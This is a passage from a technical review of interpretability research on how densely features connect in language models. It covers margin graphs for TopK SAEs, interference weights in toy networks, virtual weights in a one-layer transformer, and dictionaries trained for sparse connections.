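$$\hat{a}_{\text{standard}} = a + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat{a}_{\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\big).$$

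Li proves that the margin graph is exact whenever the part of the model between the two layers responds linearly to the intervention.

On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Such changes are common because many features score close to the cutoff. The features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in activations. The next table gives median errors for some of the pairs, for zeroing a feature and for reducing it by a tenth.

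| SAE pair | Standard, zeroed | Margin, zeroed | Standard, reduced by a tenth | Margin, reduced by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

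The standard graph is accurate for small changes to a feature but poor for the full ablations that researchers usually perform. The ReLU pair has little of this problem, because a ReLU feature that switches on rises from zero, whereas a TopK feature jumps straight to about the cutoff. The ReLU and TopK dictionaries were also trained differently, so the selection rule may not explain the whole gap. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, whose features also jump when they cross their thresholds, but Li did not test JumpReLU features.

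When Li removed all 16 active features at a position in the first pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Rerunning the model was also faster than using the margin graph at the numbers of interventions that Li timed on a graphics processor.

### Connections to inactive features

With 16 active features in each of two neighbouring layers, a graph of active features has at most 256 edges at one token. But the later layer's dictionary has 32,768 features, and each of the 16 earlier features has a derivative to every one of them. That makes about 524,000 connections, nearly all nonzero. A graph of active features leaves out more than 99.9 per cent of these before any pruning.

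Very few of the omitted connections have any effect in a given intervention. In the first pair, about one feature entered the selection per intervention, averaged over zeroing, halving and reducing by a tenth. The size of a connection poorly predicts which feature will enter. When Li picked the inactive features with the largest predicted increase in score, 2.6 per cent of the picks were right. Picking those closest to the cutoff was right 43 per cent of the time, and combining the two criteria, as the margin graph does, was right 85 per cent of the time. A weak connection to a feature just below the cutoff can therefore have an effect when a strong connection to a feature far below it has none.

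It is less clear that the omitted connections affect the language model itself. Li wrote each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M to predict how zeroing or weakening a feature would change the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which is worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

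Li traces this reversal to the part of the model's activity that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. When one feature replaces another, the reconstruction jumps by roughly the cutoff times the distance between the two features' directions, however small the intervention. The model's own activity changes smoothly, so the unreconstructed part must jump the opposite way to cancel this. Li's test held that part fixed, which left the jump uncancelled. The features that entered accounted for only 8 per cent of the true effect on the preference. On this one task and one pair of dictionaries, much of the switching seems to come from the selection rule, which supports the view that density is an artefact of the method.

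The same effect makes predictions over several layers less accurate. Li predicted activations two layers ahead by converting the change into features at the middle layer and back. The median error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. When Li instead carried the change through both layers in the residual stream and selected features only at the end, the error fell to 0.053. Ameisen and colleagues found their discrepancies in transcoders, not SAEs, so the cause may differ, but in both cases errors build up when a prediction passes through features at successive layers.

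### Graphs from different training runs

Features near the cutoff also affect how closely graphs from different training runs match. Li trained SAEs on the same two layers of Pythia-70M with six random seeds, then rewrote each feature direction from one seed as a sparse combination of directions from another. Measured by squared weight, the second seed's graph reproduced 85 per cent of the first seed's graph of active features when it included all its features, but 47 per cent when it included only its active ones.

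Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11 per cent. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, a tenth is about 1,600, compared with 32 active features. A graph large enough to agree across seeds would therefore be far too big to read. The edges in a readable graph depend partly on which of several nearly tied features a particular training run happened to put above the cutoff.

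### Suppressed features

A feature can also be inactive because other features suppress it. Haiku's "can't answer" features, for example, are inactive on the Michael Jordan prompt, which is partly why the model answers. A researcher who already suspects that such a feature matters can add it to the graph by hand, but Ameisen and colleagues note that this gives up some of the method's main advantage, which is letting people explore without a hypothesis. Adding every inactive feature is impractical because a dictionary of 30 million features has 600 million possible nodes on a 20-token prompt, compared with about 4,700 active ones.

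Ameisen and colleagues raise the possibility of ablating active features to find inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from switching on. In Li's terms, these are features whose negative margin is smaller than the change a single ablation causes. This search would find features near the cutoff as well as strongly suppressed ones, and the grammar result suggests that many of those near the cutoff would have little effect on the output.

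Removing features one at a time would also miss features with more than one suppressor. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 5, receives a total of 7 from most of its inputs and gets −4 from each of two others. Removing either suppressor raises its total from −1 to 3, which is still too low, but removing both raises it to 7 and switches the feature on. A graph with 4,700 active features has about 11 million pairs to try. The search for suppressed features therefore has the same problem as the graph itself, because testing connections one at a time may not reveal a mechanism spread over several of them.

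## Small networks in which every connection can be checked

Nobody can test every pair of features in a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a small enough network, though, researchers can delete weights one at a time and measure the effect. If they also design the task, they know in advance which connections the network needs, so they can tell a useful weight from a by-product of superposition.

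### A network whose correct connections are known

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues compress a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Olah and colleagues use the same network to study connections. Combining the two steps gives $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ux + b)$, where $U = W^{\top}W$ contains a virtual weight from every input feature to every output feature. The task is to pass each feature through unchanged, so $U$ would ideally have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The narrow middle layer limits the rank of $U$, which makes this impossible, and the nonzero weights off the diagonal are side effects of the compression.

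The network represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active on 2 per cent of inputs, so about two are active at once. Of the 10,000 virtual weights, 100 are useful and the other 9,900 would ideally be zero.

Olah and colleagues trained this network twice with different random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the training data. They plotted each weight from one run against the same weight from the other. The 100 useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. The task was the same in both runs, but how the features shared 20 dimensions depended on chance.

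Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared the weights from features to output tokens in two language models. The histograms of weights in the toy network and in language models also look alike, most closely when Olah and colleagues stop training the toy network early. This resemblance is indirect evidence that suggests real language models have interference weights too. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary and to have low confidence in its claims.

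Agreement between seeds works as a test for useful weights only if the two runs arrange their features differently, and some toy networks settle into the same regular arrangement every time. In one setting, with each feature active a quarter of the time, the features form pentagons in which any two are 72 or 144 degrees apart, giving overlaps of 0.31 or −0.81. An unwanted weight of −0.81 is nearly as large in magnitude as a wanted weight of 1, although the ReLU sets its effect to zero whenever the target has no other input.

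### Two definitions of an interference weight

Nobody knows the correct table for a language model, so a definition of interference has to rely on something else. Olah and colleagues discuss two such definitions.

One compares the network with an ideal version of itself. Imagine a larger network with a separate, freely adjustable weight for each pair of features, trained on the same task. Its weights are the ideal weights, and the interference is whatever is left over:

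$$U_{\text{interference}} = U - U_{\text{ideal}} .$$

The other looks at the loss. It asks how much the loss $L$ changes when a single weight goes to zero:

$$\Delta L_{ij} = L(\text{with } U_{ij} = 0) - L(\text{with } U_{ij} \text{ unchanged}).$$

The weight is useful if $\Delta L_{ij}$ is positive and interference if it is zero or negative. The two definitions can disagree, as these invented cases show.

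| Case | Learned weight | Ideal weight | Loss after deletion | Interference, by comparison with the ideal | Verdict, by effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful connection, weakened by compression | 0.6 | 0.9 | Rises | −0.3 | Useful |
| Overlap between unrelated features | 0.2 | 0 | Falls | 0.2 | Interference |
| Overlap between features that occur together | 0.2 | 0 | Rises | 0.2 | Useful |

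*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes the last case in networks trained to compress and recover correlated features. If the features vary together strongly enough, a network can arrange them so that each one's overlap with the others reinforces its own signal, and the ReLU does not need to suppress it. This happens in networks with a very narrow middle layer and in networks trained with a penalty on large weights. The main toy network of Olah and colleagues cannot show this effect because its features are independent.

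One experiment correlated the features by splitting them into two sets of 100 that were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them and included very large negative values. Such a weight either does nothing or helps keep the wrong set off, and its size isn't enough to tell which.

Both definitions take a lot of compute to apply. Comparing a model with its ideal version requires storing and training a weight for every pair of features, and measuring each weight's effect on the loss requires a separate test for every pair. With 10 million features, that is up to 100 trillion weights or tests. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson, uses the definition based on loss.

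### Why a size cutoff fails

In the 100-feature network, the useful weights are clearly larger than the rest, so discarding small weights is enough to find them. This works less well in real models. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) where the connections that make sense overlap in size with those that don't.

To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues gave a network a harder target than copying its input:

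$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v), \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{up}W_{down}\,x + b).$$

The left-hand formula is the task and the right-hand one is the network. The task has 128 inputs and 128 outputs, divided into 8 blocks of 16. Inputs affect only outputs in their own block, and one in ten of the possible connections inside a block exists, with a random strength between 0 and 1. That makes about 205 real connections among 16,384 virtual weights. The network has to pass all 128 inputs through 16 dimensions. Each input is active 30 per cent of the time, so about 38 are active at once and the interference is severe.

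In the trained network, real and interference weights overlap in size. Suppose an output should respond to feature P with strength 0.9 and to feature Q with strength 0.1. Feature R is irrelevant to the output, but its direction overlaps with P's by 0.25, so the output also responds to R with strength of about 0.22. A cutoff of 0.15 keeps R and deletes Q, and no cutoff keeps Q without R. This happens because the real connections differ widely in strength, and the interference from the strong ones is larger than the weak ones.

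Shi and colleagues also conclude in their survey that no size threshold separates the two kinds. However, Olah and colleagues could not find a version of the toy model that kept this behaviour once training had fully converged, so it may describe a network partway through training better than a finished one.

Olah and colleagues tried several substitutes for the loss test that take less compute: the size of the weight, the co-activation corrections ERA and TWERA, and how often both features are active together. They counted a weight as real if deleting it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The results were much more promising when they scored each method by the share of the total benefit it recovered instead of the number of real weights it found, because missing a weight with little effect on the loss then lowers the score only slightly.

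Deleting one weight at a time can also mislead. Suppose an output receives +0.5 from one irrelevant feature and −0.5 from another, and the two are always active together. Deleting either weight leaves an error of 0.5 and raises the loss, so both weights appear useful, although deleting both would change nothing.

Arora and colleagues raise this objection in *Matryoshka attribution*. They rebuilt the 128-feature network with the compressing matrix $W_{down}$ frozen at random values, because that reproduced the original behaviour most reliably. The network had a lower loss with only the top weights in their learned ranking than with all its weights. Some of this network's connections were therefore harmful, and a method that considers weights jointly could find them.

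### A transformer written out weight by weight

Turner, Wu and Batson studied the question in a real but tiny language model, the one-layer transformer that completes ACETYLCHOLINE. It has four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, and it learned from about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. They rewrote the whole model as virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits, all of which a person can name. A logit is the score the model gives a candidate next token before converting scores to probabilities.

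In attention, query-key (QK) weights determine how strongly one token attends to another, and output-value (OV) weights determine what the attended token contributes. The numbers below are for 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions and four heads.

| Family | What a weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | The current token or position to a next-token score | 21.0 million |
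| Tokens to features | The current token or position to a feature | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | A feature to a next-token score | 16.8 million |
| Tokens through OV to logits | An attended token or position to a score, for each head | 83.9 million |
| Tokens through OV to features | An attended token or position to a feature, for each head | 83.9 million |
| QK | Two tokens or positions to an attention score, for each head | 104.9 million |

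Together the six families hold about 331 million weights. The rewritten model computes its own attention patterns, whereas attribution graphs hold them fixed. Its output exactly matches the transformer's once a correction for the transcoder's error is added, because the transformer has no normalisation and so each path from a token to a logit is a fixed product of matrices.

All this concerns the weights as a whole. At any one token, the direct path to the logits has only two active sources, the token itself and its position, so a graph of a single prompt would include only a small fraction of the table's entries.

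### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson calculate a weight's effectiveness, its influence on the output probabilities, as follows. Let $a$ be the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits of all the candidate tokens, and $p$ the model's probabilities for those tokens. Then

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over text and $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance of the added amounts, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight, and its name in statistics is the Fisher metric. A weight that raised every logit equally would have a variance of zero, as it should, because the probabilities would stay the same.

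For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of a single token $j$, the formula becomes

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

A weight that pushes towards a very unlikely token has almost no effect. Suppose $w$ and $s$ are both 1. If the model gives token $j$ a probability of 0.5, the effectiveness is 0.125. If it gives the token a probability of 0.0001, the effectiveness is 0.00005, which is 2,500 times smaller for the same weight.

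Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight goes to zero, the same $\Delta L$ as in the toy networks. For a weight into the logit of token $j$ it has an exact formula, with $t$ the token that actually comes next:

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,s w\,\mathbb{1}(j=t) + \ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big)\Big].$$

The left term counts only when $j$ is the right answer, and it measures the support $j$ would lose without the weight. The right term is negative when the weight promotes $j$, because removing the weight would leave more probability for the other tokens. If $sw = 1$ and $p_j = 0.01$, the weight adds about 0.006 nats of loss each time $j$ is wrong and removes about 0.994 each time $j$ is right. (A nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural.) The weight therefore lowers the average loss if $j$ is right more often than about once in 158 occasions. Most weights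 help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding even the sign of a weight's average effect takes a great deal of text.

Turner, Wu and Batson estimated the effectiveness of every weight using about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes a lot of compute to measure for weights that end at features or attention scores, so they measured it on samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

### What the largest weights do

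In the ACETYLCHOLINE example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" can only do harm. Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, the left term of the helpfulness formula is always zero and the right term is always negative. The harm is slight because the model rarely gives "utions" a meaningful probability.

The correct answer, "E", comes from combining three paths, none of which ranks it first. The top-scoring continuation is " Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. "E" ranks first overall because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the next few are also plausible upper-case continuations.

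Weight size is a poor guide to effectiveness here partly because the weights from "IN" are similar in size. Their median size is about a third of the largest, whereas the median effectiveness is about a ten-thousandth of the largest. Effectiveness varies smoothly over ten orders of magnitude, with no gap separating real connections from interference.

A feature's largest weights are only sometimes meaningful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, all of which help. Another responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are for tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but harmful weights are still mixed with helpful ones near the top.

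A feature that is active on newlines in code gets its largest positive inputs from positions, yet a token's position in the text has little net effect on it. Position information reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions cancel almost exactly. The remainder never exceeds about 30 per cent of the feature's activation threshold.

The important weights are the negative ones from whitespace tokens. Within code, attention gives the feature about the same input on a space as on a newline, and the negative weights keep it from activating on the space. The newline's weight is weakly positive and easy to overlook in a list sorted by size. Ranking by effectiveness makes the negative weights easier to see because it accounts for inhibition.

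They also sampled 1,111 weights from all six families. The least effective weights do almost nothing, those in the middle range are a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective are all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training evidently corrects harmful weights with large effects but leaves many with small effects uncorrected.

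### How many of the weights can go

If most virtual weights are interference, it should be possible to delete them and interpret the rest. Turner, Wu and Batson deleted weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on text held out of training.

| Weights deleted | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | about 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | about 99 million | 0.011 |
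| 85% | about 50 million | 0.070 |
| 99% | about 3 million | Large: performance badly damaged |

A model that guessed uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would have a loss of 8.32. This model has a loss of 3.38, an improvement of 4.94 nats. Deleting 85 per cent of the weights loses about 1.4 per cent of that improvement. Deleting weights by size does much worse at every level of deletion.

At least two thirds of the table is dispensable, which is good evidence that much of the density in virtual weights is unnecessary. Even so, many weights remain. Each logit has 29,696 possible inputs across the three families that end at logits, and would still have about 4,450 after the 85 per cent cut if the cuts fell evenly. The 99 per cent cut, which leaves roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, breaks the model.

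A better ranking might allow more weights to be removed, so Turner, Wu and Batson estimated the limit from the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. On average, 47.6 per cent of them help, 12.7 per cent do nothing and about 40 per cent do harm. The harm is small, since the total benefit of the helpful weights in the sample is about 13 times the total damage of the harmful ones.

Counting helpful weights treats a crucial connection the same as a nearly worthless one. Most of the total helpfulness comes from far fewer weights. An estimated 2.43 per cent of the weights, about 8 million, account for 90 per cent of it, and 13.6 per cent, about 45 million, account for 99 per cent.

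Which of these figures to quote depends on how much loss is tolerable. If the benefits of single weights added up, giving up 10 per cent of the total benefit would increase the loss by around half a nat, which is a serious drop in quality, and giving up 1 per cent would increase it by around 0.05. The smaller increase is close to the one measured when keeping only the most effective 15 per cent of weights. This rough agreement supports Turner, Wu and Batson's suspicion that no way of scoring these weights would do much better than the one they used.

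Interactions between weights could still alter that estimate. All the helpfulness figures come from deleting one weight at a time, and the newline feature shows that real weights do cancel in groups. Some of the 47.6 per cent may be helpful only because they offset other weights that could be deleted at the same time. Learning a ranking by deleting weights jointly, as was done for the toy network, might give a smaller set.

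### Whether the density lies in the model or in the description

Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that "the model is still dense in this basis", and they attribute this to the basis, meaning the choice of tokens, positions and features as the units to connect. The same computation can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word and 1,500 can begin one, and the model has learned that a new word follows a finished one. Written as direct connections between tokens, this rule takes 1.5 million weights, all of them helpful. With one intermediate unit for "the word has ended", it takes 2,500, but scoring the individual weights in the first version would not produce the second.

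Earlier attempts to change the units had mixed results. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes a change of coordinates designed to reduce interactions between layers. In a small transformer trained on modular addition and in a small image classifier, this method gave sparser and more interpretable interactions than principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation. In language models, the interactions were sparser only in some layers, and the new units were no easier to interpret. The method allows no more units than there are dimensions, so it could not have separated features in superposition.

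Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Training favours decompositions in which only a few pieces are necessary on any token. It must be possible to remove the others in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output, and an adversarial search looks for combinations that do change it.

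In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the pieces of the attention layers typically span several heads. If the same is true of the one-layer model, its heads are the wrong units, which would matter a great deal because the three families that treat each head separately hold 273 million of the 331 million virtual weights. The Shi survey reports that between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces stay in use whether Bushnaq and colleagues allow half or four times the usual number. Transcoders, by contrast, find more features whenever researchers allow more.

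It is too early to say that these pieces solve the problem. An adversarial search that altered only pieces the method had marked as unnecessary changed the output moderately after 20 steps (a KL divergence of 0.83) and drastically after 320 steps (40.2). Bushnaq and colleagues argue that too strict a test can exploit random interference in circuits that a prompt doesn't use, though they accept that those circuits are slightly involved in the output. Turner, Wu and Batson expect the virtual weights between such pieces to contain much the same interference, because the pieces still communicate through the residual stream.

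A flawed transcoder could account for some of the density. Turner, Wu and Batson report that several of its features are polysemantic, and a feature that mixes two concepts needs the connections of both. The neuron-like transcoder features that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied would carry over whatever their neurons mix together. They also found the opposite in Gemma 3 4B, where features for "red" seem to combine several neurons, none of which represents the colour cleanly. But only 37 per cent of the one-layer model's virtual weights start or end at a transcoder feature. The direct weights from tokens to logits, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", involve neither the transcoder nor the attention heads.

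The model was also still improving when training stopped, so some of its weak weights may not have reached their final values. In the 100-feature toy network, longer training made the useful weights agree perfectly between runs but did not remove interference, and training cannot remove the limit on rank. Longer training might therefore shrink the middle range of slightly helpful and slightly harmful weights without making the table sparse. Repeating the analysis on the same model at several stages of training would test this.

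The remaining possibility is that the computation is dense in any units. A one-layer model uses much of its capacity to predict which tokens tend to follow which. Hundreds of tokens may follow a common one, each at its own rate, and any weight that improves the model's estimate of one of those rates lowers the loss a little. On this reading, the 2.43 per cent of weights that provide most of the benefit are the model's main rules, and the rest are small statistical corrections whose number would not fall with a change of units.

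The one-layer results fit this explanation about as well as they fit the idea that a better basis exists. The table of virtual weights must have a shorter description, since the model produces all of it from far fewer parameters, and this favours a better basis. But the units of that description may not mean anything to a person. Density in one trained model also does not show that its task requires dense interactions. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), transformers trained with the vast majority of their weights at zero use simpler circuits for specific tasks than ordinary transformers do.

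## Training dictionaries and models to have fewer connections

Ordinary dictionaries are not trained to have few connections, so finding many connections between their features doesn't show that the network needs them. A fairer test is to train for few connections and measure how much worse the results get. Researchers have done this with dictionaries, leaving the network unchanged, and with networks themselves, by keeping most of the weights at zero during training. If a dictionary with few connections describes a network almost as well as an ordinary dictionary does, at least some of the density came from the ordinary training method. If it describes the network much worse, the network may depend on many small influences, or the new training method may have failed to find a better dictionary.

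### Early attempts to find sparse links

Researchers working with Pythia-70M at first left the SAEs as they were and tried to learn the links between them. They trained a matrix $W$ to predict the feature activations after an MLP, $a_{out}$, from those before it, $a_{in}$, with a penalty on the size of its entries:

$$L = \lVert a_{out} - W a_{in} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_{ij} |W_{ij}| .$$

To test whether a linear formula could stand in for an MLP, they also trained a small MLP to make the same predictions, with no penalty on either. The linear formula was nearly as accurate for 78 per cent of the features in one layer and for 96 to 99 per cent in the next four, though the cutoff for "nearly" was arbitrary. With the penalty on, some formulas were short enough to read. The formula for one output feature was 0.26 times a feature for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old", plus 0.10 times one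 for "young". Another was 0.68 times a feature for words like "said", minus 0.21 times a feature for the same words after a quotation, so the output feature was active on "said" mainly where no quotation came before it.

These formulas have the same weakness as the regressions of Yin and colleagues, since predicting one feature from others does not show that the network computes it that way. They also use the dictionaries unchanged, so if an SAE has split a concept into 50 features, a formula that depends on the concept must include all 50.

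Dunefsky instead tried to change the dictionary, by training a transcoder with an extra penalty on the virtual weights from its features to those of an SAE on the MLP's output. Dunefsky wrote that this "didn't quite work out". This may be because the penalty covers every pair of features, including pairs that are never active together. Because of the rank limit, a dictionary can't bring nearly all of those weights to zero while keeping its features distinguishable.

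### Penalising connections between active features

Farnik and colleagues penalise only the connections between features that are active on the same token. They train two TopK SAEs together, one on the MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$, with the loss

$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{t,s} |J_{ts}| .$$

MSE is the mean squared reconstruction error, $k$ is the number of features active on each side (usually 32), and $J_{ts}$ is the derivative of output feature $t$ with respect to input feature $s$. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss trains two ordinary SAEs. The pair trained with $\lambda > 0$ is called a Jacobian SAE.

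For dictionaries of 32,000 features and a batch of 1,000 tokens, the full Jacobian would have about a trillion entries. Only the 1,024 per token between active features can be nonzero, so Farnik and colleagues compute just those. They worked out a formula for them, which avoids a separate backward pass for each output feature:

$$J_{active} = E\,W_2\,\Phi\,W_1\,D .$$

The columns of $D$ are the decoder directions of the active input features, and the rows of $E$ are the encoder directions of the active output features. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's weights, and $\Phi$ holds the slope of each neuron's activation function at its current input. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE, so the Jacobian penalty added only about 6 minutes per pair.

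The penalty shrinks entries without making them exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues counted how many exceeded small thresholds such as 0.01. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, over 10 million tokens, Jacobian SAEs produced far fewer large entries than ordinary SAEs. A $\lambda$ of about 0.5 made the Jacobian much sparser, and the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well. For Pythia-70M the best value was about 1. Above 1, every measure of quality got worse, almost entirely in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues do not know why. The features' automatic interpretability scores were about the same as those of ordinary SAEs.

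If sparsity is measured by counting entries above a threshold, a Jacobian can look sparser when its entries have only shrunk. Suppose a target has four incoming derivatives of 4, 1, 1 and 1. Halving them all gives 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, while concentrating them might give 4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.9, either change cuts the count from four to one, but only the second makes the derivatives sparser. The largest entry distinguishes the two changes, because halving reduces it to 2 and concentrating leaves it at 4. Farnik and colleagues made a similar check by comparing measures that emphasise the largest entries with measures that emphasise the total. They found that the Jacobian had become slightly smaller, but most of the change was a real increase in sparsity.

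A derivative measures the effect of a very small change, so a connection with a derivative near zero might still matter when a feature switches off. To test this, Farnik and colleagues varied one input feature at a time and recorded the response of an active output feature. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, 88 per cent of the relationships were linear, 10 per cent were flat and then jumped, and 2 per cent were neither. When they lowered an input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5), the derivative predicted the size of the change in 97.7 per cent of pairs.

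This test covers only pairs in which both features are already active. Li found that zeroing one feature usually changes which features the next SAE selects, and a newly selected feature has no entry in this Jacobian. A sparse Jacobian is therefore good evidence about influences among the active features, but it does not show how many features just below the cutoff also depend on each input.

### Whether the sparsity comes from the network

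A dictionary trained with a penalty on connections might find a sparse structure in the network or impose one on it. To test this, Farnik and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a transformer with randomly reset weights, which has learned nothing. The Jacobians were much sparser for the trained network, and the penalty also increased sparsity by a larger proportion there. Interpretability scores would not have shown this difference, since Heap and three of the same researchers had earlier found that ordinary SAEs score about equally on trained and random transformers.

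The penalty had the same opportunity to impose sparsity on both networks, so this is the most direct evidence that Jacobian SAEs pick up something the network learned. But the comparison relies on threshold counts, so the trained network would also look sparser if training had only weakened the MLP's effects without concentrating them. The check on large and small entries doesn't rule this out, because it tests the effect of the penalty, not of training.

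A sparse connection may also explain little. One of the strongest in layer 15 of Pythia-410M joins an input feature and an output feature that are both active on the token before "'t" in words like "didn't" and "couldn't". Its derivative reaches about 0.4, while the median pair of features has an average derivative of about 0.0007 in magnitude. The connection is easy to label, but the MLP seems mostly to pass on something an earlier layer had already computed.

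Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues ran a stricter test with their benchmark, *SCALAR*. They rank all the connections between two SAEs by estimated importance, keep the top $n$, and recompute each later feature from only the earlier features still connected to it. They then measure how much the model's predictions change. The score is the area under the curve of these changes across many values of $n$, so a low score means a few connections are enough to keep the predictions nearly the same. The main tests used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare.

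Jacobian SAEs scored only 8.5 per cent better than ordinary TopK SAEs when summed over the layers. They were 24.5 and 9.6 per cent better in the two middle layers and 14 per cent worse in the last. In the first layer their score was about seven times that of the ordinary SAEs, although both scores were tiny and the penalty was probably badly tuned. The score also counts reconstruction errors, so a dictionary with sparser connections can lose its advantage if it describes the activations less accurately. Even so, a much sparser Jacobian did not produce a much smaller set of connections that the model could run on.

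Jacobian SAEs can't be trained effectively across a whole transformer block, so Fillingham and colleagues propose the Staircase SAE, which doesn't penalize connections. Each layer's dictionary contains all the features of the earlier layers plus new ones of its own, so a concept that persists across layers can remain one feature instead of becoming a new one at each layer. In their tests, 55 to 75 per cent of a layer's active features came from earlier layers.

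Whether this makes the connections sparser depends on the number of possible connections used as the denominator. The table compares Staircase with TopK SAEs across each transformer block. If every layer adds the same number of features, Staircase SAEs have twice as many possible connections as TopK SAEs across the first block and 20 times as many across the fourth.

| Block | Score, by number of connections | Possible connections, compared with TopK | Score, by share of connections |
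|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% better | 2 times | 53% better |
| 1 | 65% worse | 6 times | 73% better |
| 2 | 107% worse | 12 times | 83% better |
| 3 | 126% worse | 20 times | 89% better |

The last column follows almost exactly from the other two. In block 1, the Staircase score is 1.645 times the TopK score, and dividing by 6 gives 0.27, an improvement of 73 per cent. The whole relative gain in the last three blocks therefore comes from the larger number of possible connections. A reader of the graph has to follow the connections that exist, and by that measure the ordinary SAEs were sparser. Staircase SAEs did better when Fillingham and colleagues looked at the MLP and the residual path around it without attention, where the total number improved by 19 per cent. On GPT-2 Small they improved the relative score by 38.7 per cent. In a blind comparison of 1,000 features of each kind, human raters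 showed no clear preference.

### A dictionary with a fixed list of connections

The Jacobian penalty allows a feature to depend on a few sources on one token and a different few on the next. Over many tokens it could still depend on thousands. Drori requires each feature in a cross-layer transcoder to use the same short list of sources on every input. A mask $M$, whose entries are 0 or 1, decides which virtual weights exist:

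$$\tilde{a}_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_s M_{st}\,V_{st}\,\tilde{a}_s\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the dictionary's activation function and $\tilde{a}$ marks activations computed through the mask. A connection with a mask of 0 is gone, so nobody has to choose a threshold when drawing a graph. The surviving weights can be negative, which keeps inhibitory connections that co-activation measures miss. The method also includes SAEs on the attention outputs, to represent what attention heads contribute.

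A mask entry that must be 0 or 1 gives training no gradient to follow, so Drori stores a number between 0 and 1 for each entry, rounds it when computing activations, and uses the unrounded version's gradient when updating it. The loss has four terms. The first penalises errors when the dictionaries reconstruct the model's activations from its real activations, and the second penalises errors when they do so through the masked connections. The third penalises differences between the two sets of results, and the fourth penalises the number of connections. The first term is included because a network trained only through the mask could match the model's activations using entirely different mechanisms.

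Drori tested the method on Pythia-70M, with 4,096 features in each dictionary. The reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, then levelled off. Even with every connection allowed, it stayed above the error of ordinary dictionaries, because each layer works from the previous layers' slightly wrong reconstructions. The error caused by removing connections is therefore hard to separate from the error caused by running the dictionaries in sequence.

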